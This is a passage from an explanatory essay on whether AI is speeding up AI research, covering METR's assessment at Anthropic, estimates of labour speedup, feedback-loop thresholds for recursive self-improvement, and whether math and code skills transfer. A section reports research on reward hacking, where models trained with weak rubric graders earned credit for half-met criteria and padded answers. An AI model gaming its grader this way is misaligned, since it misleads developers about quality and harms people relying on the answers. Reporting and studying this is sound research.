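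For some measures, reaching infinity would be quite ordinary, even outside mathematics. Suppose an AI system makes a mistake on one task in ten, then one in a hundred, then one in a thousand. The average number of tasks per mistake rises from 10 to 100 to 1,000. If the system stops making mistakes altogether, that number becomes infinite, but the share of tasks it gets right has only risen to 100%.

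Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics, meaning one that comes from the choice of measure. METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite horizon would mean a model could do tasks like those in METR's tests perfectly at any length, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or coming up with original ideas.

Whether progress seems to be accelerating also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But Elo is logarithmic, so the programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. A true singularity would appear on either scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

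Some measures can hide a plateau. Ord gives the example of effective compute, which can keep rising after broader ability has stopped improving. Even with unlimited effective compute, present methods might not produce AI that is good at work no program can grade. Unless skill carried over from checkable tasks, a company could make its software as efficient as possible and still have AI that did some jobs worse than people.

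## Has AI already sped up AI research?

The growth models mostly describe what would happen after full automation. No company has fully automated its research, but AI already does part of it at the leading companies, so it should have had some effect on their pace.

That effect is hard to measure. In a METR trial from February to June 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source programmers about 20% slower. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls that the same programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR started another trial that August, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that their absence probably made AI look less useful than it was, and that the data are unreliable.

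METR's pilot comparing Claude Fable 5 with the older Opus 4.6 avoids this problem because every participant gets AI. But it can show only what a newer model adds over an older one, and it used a single task that a program can grade. Determining whether a company's overall progress has sped up requires evidence from inside the company.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, a small METR team examined Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with its staff. METR published the results on November 5 in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score.

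According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests two possible reasons for the gap. Anthropic's scores for its older models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that the pace has about doubled, but it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

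This finding covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear answers that a benchmark can score. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks works best on these tasks. Anthropic's models could therefore be improving twice as fast at them but no faster at managing a project or choosing a research direction. METR is uncertain how far the result applies to broader work. It also notes that models already score close to the maximum on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

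METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident it can rule out faster growth in training compute. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

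Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was withholding information that could speed up other developers. Partway through, it also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety.

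METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. One member of the METR team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Anthropic's incentives were also mixed, because a high estimate might impress investors but might also bring in regulators. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling on the industry to slow down.

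### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, because progress also depends on chips. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much more. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

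1. **From total progress to software progress.** Models improve through better software and through more training compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, so software must supply all of the extra progress. If each used to supply half of the total, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to between 2 and 3 because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
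2. **From software progress to labour.** Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between them, is 1. Progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour.
3. **Allowing for harder ideas.** Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Growth in staff and chips used to make up for this at the old pace, but the human staff is still growing at about its old rate. AI's contribution therefore has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. After several months of faster progress, Cotra thinks the necessary increase in labour may be about tenfold.

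Cotra means that it is as if each researcher could do ten days of work in every calendar day. This is different from having the output of a ten-person team, because ten people get in each other's way. Anthropic's staff informally estimated that they were working about twelve times faster, which is surprisingly close to her result. But this is weak confirmation, because the programmers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI was helping them.

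Small changes in METR's estimate change the final result a lot because the second step squares the output of the first. The table applies these two steps to four of METR's figures, assuming that software used to supply half of all progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| METR's estimate of overall pace | Pace of software progress | Labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest analysis) | 1.2 | 1.4 times |
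| 1.4 (models from all developers) | 1.8 | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.8 | 7.8 times |
| 2.9 (highest analysis) | 4.8 | 23 times |

In July, Kwa had taken a different approach, starting from how much code Anthropic's staff were producing. In the second quarter of 2026, each contributor added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI has helped with nothing else, then in a simple economic model their total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

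The true figure could be lower if AI writes longer code to do the same job, or if researchers now produce code that wasn't worth writing by hand, such as Kwa's example of a web page for viewing an AI agent's runs. It could be higher if AI also helps with the rest of the work. Speeding up everything except coding by 1.3 times would raise the estimate from 2.8 to 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

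That is far below tenfold, but the two estimates describe different months, and Anthropic released stronger models in between. They also use different definitions of a doubling. Kwa guesses that AI will double the pace of research and development when labour is about 3.5 times as productive. His formula gives labour slightly more weight than Cotra's does and leaves out her first and third steps. If software has to improve three times as fast, as in her first step, his formula requires about seven times the labour. The two methods are therefore fairly similar in how they convert labour into progress. The estimates differ over how much extra labour AI was supplying, for which there is little evidence besides counts of code and the impressions of staff.

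### Were extra chips part of the cause?

Cotra's second step assumes that compute for experiments has grown no faster than before. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers can test more ideas has a strong incentive to give them more chips for testing.

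His model makes software progress proportional to

$$L^{0.55} \times K^{0.45}$$

where $L$ is research labour and $K$ is research compute. Suppose AI triples $L$, and the company responds by tripling $K$. Progress then triples, but AI's direct contribution is only 55% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the extra compute supplies the other 45%. If METR's 80% is really the joint effect of AI and the compute that followed it, AI's own share is 55% of that, or 44%.

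This would also change Cotra's result. Her second step needs nine times the labour to triple the pace of software progress, while Tadepalli's company needs three times the labour and three times the compute.

Some evidence suggests that chips have become more important at Anthropic. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes an Anthropic researcher as saying that ideas and compute now limit the work, and code no longer does. The company is certainly buying more compute. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

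But growth in compute explains an acceleration only if the growth itself got faster. If research compute had been rising fourfold every year since 2023, it would have contributed as much to the old pace as to the new one. Tadepalli's argument holds only if Anthropic's research compute began growing faster, perhaps because the company took chips away from other uses. No one can tell from total spending whether this happened. Extra chips also become more expensive once they have to come from paying customers or from training the next model, and a company facing steeply rising costs would add fewer of them.

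METR's 80% and Tadepalli's 44% could both be right. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made them more useful, the whole effect is attributable to AI, including the part that came from the chips. But a software-only explosion involves no extra chips, so Tadepalli's share is the better guide to that case. In his example, tripling labour while research compute stayed on its old path would raise the pace of software progress only 1.8-fold.

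### A faster pace or a self-sustaining loop?

Even if AI caused the entire doubling in pace, an explosion need not follow. A new tool could double a company's rate of progress once and have no further effect on it. The company would then make ten years' worth of progress at the old pace every five years, without accelerating. Acceleration sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

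In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham outlined on METR's website a new paper that models how AI may accelerate AI research, and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself. The growth equation gives a simple version of such a threshold for research that is only partly automated. Let $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) be the percentage by which effective research labour rises when AI improves by 1%. The growth rate of software quality is then proportional to $A^{\lambda\varepsilon-\beta}$, so progress keeps accelerating only if

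$$r\varepsilon > 1$$

where $r$ is again $\lambda/\beta$. Under full automation, $\varepsilon$ is 1 and the condition is the familiar $r > 1$. While people still do part of the work, $\varepsilon$ is usually lower, and $r$ has to be higher to compensate. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, for example, $r$ has to be above 2.

Kwa's figures allow a rough guess at $\varepsilon$. Anthropic's code output per person rose from 2.5 times its old level in late 2025 to eight times in the second quarter of 2026. By his square-root rule, research labour became about 1.8 times as productive in that half-year. $\varepsilon$ is then about 0.25 if the effective compute behind Anthropic's models grew tenfold over the same period, or about 0.53 if it grew threefold.

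Combining these with two of the central estimates of $r$, 1.07 for AI efficiency and 1.89 for language models, gives values of $r\varepsilon$ from about 0.3 to 1.0, which is between a third of the strength the loop needs and just about enough. The guess leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding, which biases it downward. It also counts wordy and barely useful code as real output and ignores the limited supply of chips for experiments, both of which bias it upward.

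Naam's estimate is much lower. He calculated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2 on this scale. He argued that maintaining the pace of AI progress has taken exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI to avoid slowing down. He also argued that real research is much harder than benchmarks suggest, and that there were no signs of runaway acceleration.

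METR's assessment came out less than six weeks later and is evidence against the last of these points, at least for well-specified tasks at one company. It is weaker evidence against the rest of Naam's argument. Cotra says that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace, which is close to Naam's point about better AI and slowing down. A weak feedback loop can also still double the pace when combined with enough money and chips. Naam expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, and he acknowledges that he could be underestimating AI, as many forecasters have before him.

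By contrast, Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement).

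The index can't yet show which of them is right. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Adding the company's unreleased models rules out that reading and makes the line steeper, but the line is still straight. Self-sustaining acceleration would make it bend upwards and keep bending even if the company's supply of chips stopped growing. A year of data from a company whose computing budget roughly quadruples every year can't test that.

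The loop might also be weak now and strong later. By Amdahl's law, most of the benefit of automation comes near the end, so $\varepsilon$ could rise quickly as AI takes over the last human tasks. Measuring $\varepsilon$ below the threshold in 2026 would not rule out its crossing the threshold later.

### Signs that people named in advance

Several people and organisations said in advance what would persuade them that AI was seriously accelerating its own development. These statements are especially useful because people can easily reinterpret evidence once they have seen it.

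Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how fast its models improve. As Cotra describes the July 2026 version, the company must judge whether its models are improving twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and whether automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in the documents for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. The comparison is inexact because METR's baseline was the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, and the fastest period before AI contributed much may have been quicker.

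Anthropic's statements about how much AI speeds up research changed considerably within a few months. In April, it described the effect as well short of a doubling. In August, its public risk report said that AI had made research significantly faster, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the actual speedup could plausibly have passed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

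METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been harsher about the previous report, from February, finding that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few people and badly framed questions.

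Ryan Greenblatt, who devised the formula that Tadepalli uses, named a different sign in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Anthropic's staff had said in a March survey that AI had roughly quadrupled their output. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was helping as much as if everyone did everything at four times the speed, which is the measure that matters. If he came to believe it was, he would radically shorten his timelines.

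Whether that sign has appeared depends on the calculation. Cotra's tenfold estimate is well past it, but Kwa's estimate for the spring and the threefold increase in the example based on Tadepalli's argument both fall short. The pace has exceeded Greenblatt's expectations. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and even if AI caused just 44% of METR's 1.9-fold acceleration, that alone would raise the pace about 1.4-fold. Mowshowitz adds that METR's result is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

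Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so much of the acceleration came from Anthropic becoming a larger part of the total, which would raise the combined growth rate even if neither company grew faster than before. Todd would count it as a real acceleration if Anthropic kept growing about tenfold a year after it came to earn most of the revenue. Even then, revenue would be an indirect sign of faster research, because customers can find new uses for AI whether or not research has sped up.

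METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes what experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, thought would make a threefold acceleration more likely. Neither group would learn much from AI beating people at research tasks that take a day, since many of them already expected that by 2027. The most demanding sign, AI outperforming human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, would be more informative. If that happened, the experts' median probability of a threefold acceleration would be 20.5%, and the superforecasters' 18%.

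No published test has shown this yet. The longest time horizon METR reports for public models is 27 hours, on tasks with checkable answers, and a working month is about 160 hours. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach a working month in about nine months, but only for checkable tasks and with a 50% chance of success. The forecasters were thinking of open-ended research, where nobody has specified in advance what a right answer looks like.

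## Would skill in mathematics and code carry over to other domains?

Like open-ended research, many other kinds of work, such as treating patients, running a company and negotiating a treaty, have no answer key. An intelligence explosion confined to software would not automatically make AI better at them. The fourth claim in the chain is that the gains would spread, which could happen in three ways. Practice at mathematics and code might improve a model's reasoning in general. Developers might find ways to grade work that no program can grade today. Or automated researchers might discover learning methods that need far less feedback.

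### Training on one subject and testing on others

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 openly available reasoning models. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. The training method was the best predictor of whether the gains carried over. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while models trained to imitate worked solutions often lost them.

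To rule out other differences between the models, the researchers trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in two separate ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitation of a stronger model's written reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised its score from 13.0% to 55.7% on the 2024 AIME, from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming benchmark, and from 42.6% to 57.7% on graduate-level science questions. Its average on four tests that need little reasoning, such as tests of following instructions, rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. The version trained by imitation did almost as well on the AIME, but its average on those four tests fell to 21.1%.

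Huan and colleagues summarise such results in a transferability index:

$$\text{TI} = \frac{\text{average relative gain on other tasks}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}} \times 100$$

A relative gain is the rise in a score divided by the starting score. After reinforcement learning, the index was about 80 for other reasoning tasks and 29 for tasks that need little reasoning.

Most of that 80 comes from ACPBench, a set of planning questions on which the model's score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the index would be only about 15. The starting score is also doubtful, because a later study measured the same base model at 54.3% on ACPBench. In the first test, the base model may often have failed to give its answers in the expected format, in which case training mostly corrected the format.

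In the later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train the same Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table gives some of the models' scores, in per cent, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 → 25.2 | 17.4 → 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
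| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 → 53.6 | 52.3 → 78.6 |

Mathematics training made Qwen better at science and worse at using tools, but it made Gemma worse at science and better at using tools. Qwen's score for following instructions also fell by 6.6 points, although it had risen slightly in a very similar experiment by Huan and colleagues. So a model's progress in mathematics doesn't reliably predict whether it will improve at anything else.

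Cheng and colleagues think this happens because reinforcement learning changes which strategies a model prefers. They compared Qwen's answers to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question, and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. If the strategies that earn rewards in mathematics become more common everywhere, the model will do better on tasks that need them and worse on tasks that need others. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that deliberately changing a model's reasoning strategies significantly improved its results on unfamiliar tasks. Developers may therefore have some control over what transfers.

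Mathematics may still be the best single subject to train on. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes training models in four domains and testing each in the other three. Mathematics was the only domain that helped with all the others, by up to 25.9 percentage points for general reasoning. In *ROSS* (2026), further training on mathematics improved every programming and instruction-following score, while further training on code had mixed effects on mathematics.

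Almost all of these tests have answer keys, so they provide little evidence about work that no program can grade. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) also tested conversation in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained a small Qwen model on 5,000 competition mathematics problems that included almost no programming, and its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%. On open-ended requests, where another AI model judged its answers against a standard set, its win rate rose from 4.3% to 29.9%.

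The researchers then trained the same base model on 5,000 chat requests instead, using a reward model trained to predict which answers people prefer to grade the responses. This raised the win rate to 61.2%, so training on mathematics had produced a little under half of the gain from chat training. More training on questions with answer keys did not help, since a model trained on 46 times as many reached only 30.3%. The reward model and the judge may favor similar answers, which would inflate the chat-trained model's win rate. But on a second test of open-ended requests, the chat-trained model led by 77.0% to 62.8% after an adjustment for length and formatting.

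The chat-trained model was also almost as good at mathematics as the model trained on mathematics, scoring 79.2% on a standard test compared with 79.8%. In this experiment, skill carried over more easily from conversation to mathematics than the other way round.

### Better working habits

AI agents may learn something more general than reasoning strategies. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained an open model on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks. The model improved by 4.7 to 20 points on all six other coding benchmarks they tried.

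Before training, many of the model's failures were near misses. On one benchmark, the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. After training, the model was better at covering every requirement and checking that it had not broken anything else. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned how to finish work and already had most of the knowledge it needed.

A model's way of completing tasks could be useful well outside programming. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained a model on 363 office tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and web research. None involved software engineering, but the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of repairs to real software, rose by 5.8 points. The share of attempts in which it ran formal tests of its code also nearly doubled.

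The software-only thesis depends on skills transferring from code to office work. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) provides some evidence of such transfer. Reinforcement learning across about 120,000 coding environments also improved MiMo-V2-Flash's results on other agent tasks and on general reasoning.

Both studies of working habits come from Surge AI, which sells training tasks of this kind. The largest gain, 20 points, was an increase from one success to five on a benchmark of 20 tasks. The finding is still plausible, since checking your work is useful in almost any job. But an agent also needs knowledge of the domain. One that carefully checks every step will still make mistakes in a hospital if it doesn't know how that hospital works.

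### Grading by rubric

If skills don't transfer well enough by themselves, developers can try to train models directly on work that has no answer key. The usual method is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and have another model decide which criteria each answer meets. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula for the reward:

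$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative if the criterion describes a fault. The grader sets $g_k$ to 1 if the criterion describes the answer and to 0 otherwise.

Suppose a family asks whether an elderly relative who keeps falling should take blood thinners. A rubric might give 5 points for weighing the risk of a stroke against the risk of bleeding, 3 points for asking about earlier bleeds, and 2 points for not telling the family to stop the medicine without seeing a doctor. An answer that weighs the risks, omits the question about earlier bleeds and avoids the bad advice earns (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7. Training then proceeds as it does in mathematics, with a score of 0.7 in place of right or wrong.

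*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with rubrics on 10,000 writing tasks doubled a small model's score on a writing benchmark, from 33.7 to 67.4. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work that used automatic checks for questions with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones, and got better results than with either alone.

Rubric training can transfer to other fields. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) presents a method that looks for ways to exploit a rubric and then repairs it. A model trained this way on medical tasks improved by 6.6 points on a benchmark of finance and law and by 8.0 points on one that includes chemistry and consulting. Without the repairs, the gains were 1.2 and 4.7 points.

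However, these benchmarks also rely on rubrics or AI judges, so a model that has learned to produce what its grader rewards could score higher on them without doing better work.

### How models game their graders

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this by training a small model on medical and scientific questions, with either a weak or a strong AI grader. They then had three leading models regrade the answers. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied but all three leading models rejected.

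With the weak grader, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. The weak grader often gave full credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required claim. On a separate medical benchmark, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while its score from the weak grader kept rising.

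A software explosion would supply stronger AI, and therefore better graders, but even a perfect grader can apply only the criteria in the rubric. After a model was trained in medicine with the strong grader, judges using the rubrics preferred its answers on 85.8% of the questions. When the same judges ignored the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much wordier.

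The weights suggest why, since about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding faults. Training raised the share of "include" criteria that the model met from 27.6% to 42.5%, which added roughly 13 points out of 100 to its score. Before training, the model met about half of the criteria for avoiding faults, so failing all of them would have lowered its score by only about 4 points. It could therefore gain by saying more, even if much of what it added was wrong.

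The judges were AI models, so their preferences don't prove which answers were better for patients, and the model being trained was small and old by 2026 standards. Repairing rubrics can clearly help, but listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, and training will keep producing faults that nobody listed.

### Buying and building practice

Developers can let AI practise whole jobs, rather than grading single answers, in training environments that combine a simulated workplace with tasks and a way to grade them. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments in a year. Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* that Bespoke's investors include insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Another start-up,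 Plato, sells simulated jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*).

Reed sees this spending as a sign that skills don't transfer well. He cites Mechanize, which says each of its engineers takes a week to build an environment that corrects one failure in a leading model. If practice at coding improved everything else, AI companies would not need to buy practice for each job separately. But they might also buy environments because practice in one job helps with many others, so the spending alone can't show how well skills transfer.

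AI can make training environments cheaper to build. *Rufus-Air* (2026) started with 10,000 tasks set in 1,000 synthetic environments, then removed tasks that no model could solve, which might have been faulty, and those that were too easy or too hard to teach anything. Training on the remaining 2,000 or so raised the model's scores on two tool-use benchmarks by 7.8 and 9.8 points. Discarding four-fifths of the tasks matters little when machines make them, but it would waste about 8,000 weeks of work if each had taken an engineer a week.

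Physical work is harder to simulate. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes companies developing "world models", which learn how physical surroundings behave and respond to actions. These models need their own data, and the owners of that data may not sell it. *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* (Dina, 2026) reports that one start-up turned down $500 million from OpenAI for its video-game recordings.

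A simulator also has to be accurate about what matters in the job. It is easy to check whether an agent in a simulated office has booked the right room. But if the agent designs a product, simulated customers can react only in the ways that their makers' assumptions or data suggest real customers would.

### Learning from less feedback

People learn skills with far less practice than AI needs. A learner driver may need only fifty hours at the wheel, and a new doctor does not need to have treated a million patients. Since brains can learn from so little practice, automated researchers might find a method that lets AI do the same.

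Such a method would make slow and expensive feedback practical to use. If each real-world trial costs $1,000, a million trials cost $1 billion, but 300 trials cost $300,000. Developers could then train AI on real outcomes and would need rubrics and simulated offices much less.

Current methods have plenty of room for improvement. A pass or fail grade gives at most one bit of information, however long the attempt took, while a good supervisor explains which step went wrong and why. Mehta and colleagues recover some of the missing information by giving partial credit for each requirement an attempt meets. This shows which attempt came closest even when all eight attempts at a task fail.

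The comparison with people is not quite fair, though, because a learner driver has already spent years seeing and moving, with a brain shaped by evolution. A language model has also learned from an enormous amount of text, which may be why a few hundred or a few thousand tasks can improve it noticeably. But it still needs many attempts. Mehta and colleagues' 1,700 coding tasks involved about 14,000 attempts, or about eight per task, each graded automatically. This kind of practice isn't possible in surgery, where an untrained surgeon couldn't be allowed to attempt the same operation eight times.

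AI might not find a better method quickly. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen distinguishes automated AI research from the older idea of an AI that rewrites its own thinking process. He points out that current systems have no special insight into how they work, so they would have to look for a better way to learn much as human researchers do, through theory and experiments.

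A fair test would give a model and a human trainee the same feedback on the same unfamiliar job, one the developers had not prepared the model for, and count how many cases each needed to become competent. If the number the model needed fell sharply from one generation to the next, that would be good evidence for this route. Doing familiar tasks with less computing power would not count because, as Ord points out, rapid gains in efficiency are different from rapid gains in intelligence.

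### Does the data exist only in the world?

*The Goodhart Singularity* makes the strongest case against all three routes. Reed takes the title from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. He argues that AI gets good at what it practises, and that AI companies lack the data it would need to practise most things. More efficient learning can't help without data, and simulations can't supply it. Progress outside coding therefore has to wait until AI is used throughout the economy. An AI improving itself in a closed data centre would mostly get better at its own tests.

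The transfer experiments count against the premise about practice, since models did improve at things they had not practised. Reed wrote in May 2026 that he had seen no compelling evidence that reinforcement learning produces more than piecemeal progress. The Surge AI studies, published later that year, are a partial answer to him. But the models in those studies made better use of knowledge they already had, and mathematics training made some other skills worse. This is much less transfer than a model would need to go from superhuman mathematics to running a large company.

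Reed's premise about data is more convincing. The internet contains a lot of writing about most jobs, but few records of the steps people took in doing them. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is different because the text is the work. Persuasion also happens largely in words, which may help explain why AI has already overtaken professionals at it.

Reed is right that no learning method can extract facts from data that doesn't exist, but a fast learner could collect the data on the job, as a new employee does. He replies that a closed data centre couldn't properly compare learning methods without a varied set of real problems to test them on. Researchers could partly address this by keeping some fields out of a model's training and seeing how quickly it learned them. But this would work only for fields with good records, and a learning method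 that did well there might still fail in fields without them.

He gives two reasons why simulation can't fill the gap. Automated researchers can't tell whether a simulation is accurate if they have never seen the real thing. And some of the information doesn't exist until people make choices, an argument he borrows from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody knows exactly what customers will pay for a new product before they can buy it, so even a perfect record of the past wouldn't include that information. The second argument is a good one about products and strategy, but it applies less to the working habits that a simulated office can teach, because checking a spreadsheet doesn't depend on what customers want.

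Even if Reed is right that AI must learn in the world, it could do so quickly. Noah Smith observes on Noahpinion that most people already use AI every day, and copies of a model can share what they learn. If 10,000 copies each worked in a different shop for a month, they would collect over 800 years of experience.

Smith also explains how AI might learn skills that nobody has written down. The German company Zeiss makes very precise mirrors for chip-making machines, using many small techniques that no single employee knows in full. Smith suggests that factories could record their workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and that AI could use the recordings to propose improvements. Reed would agree that the knowledge is in the factory, but the two differ more on how long it would take to extract.

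The answer depends partly on whether companies share their data, and Reed thinks those that hold it have more power than they realise. An AI company could instead build its own factories and record the work there, but he expects this to be slow and expensive. Extra copies of an AI would also not help much with some jobs because so few of those jobs exist or come open, such as chief executive of a Fortune 500 company or US president, who is elected only once every four years.

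Reed's argument therefore suggests that an AI confined to a data centre is unlikely to master every field. It is a weaker reason to expect slow progress in jobs such as customer service or bookkeeping, where millions of similar cases come up every year and the results are soon clear. It also does not apply to AI research, because AI companies can practise that on their own computers.

### Problems with little room for improvement

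Another objection is that some problems leave little room for any intelligence to do better than people. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is true of forecasting elections. Suppose chance matters so much in close elections that a perfect forecaster would get only 80% of them right, and the best human forecasters already get 77%. No AI could then beat them by more than three percentage points.

Smith quotes two people who take this idea further. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks intelligence has an optimal limit, so he compares increasing it to "making the ball rounder" rather than to making a tower taller. Clifford Sosin argues that reasoning fills the gaps between known facts without producing new ones. He thinks it works very well in mathematics and code, where the gaps are regular, but that most important things depend on complex systems whose behavior you can discover only through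 contact with reality.

Smith thinks this could be right, but he also thinks AI could transform the economy anyway. More data centres can run more copies of an AI, whereas the number of people depends on birth rates. AI can also find patterns in far more data than anyone could hold in mind. He suggests that parts of the world may follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp or explain but not too chaotic to predict. His example is human language. Researchers spent decades looking for simple principles behind it with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently.

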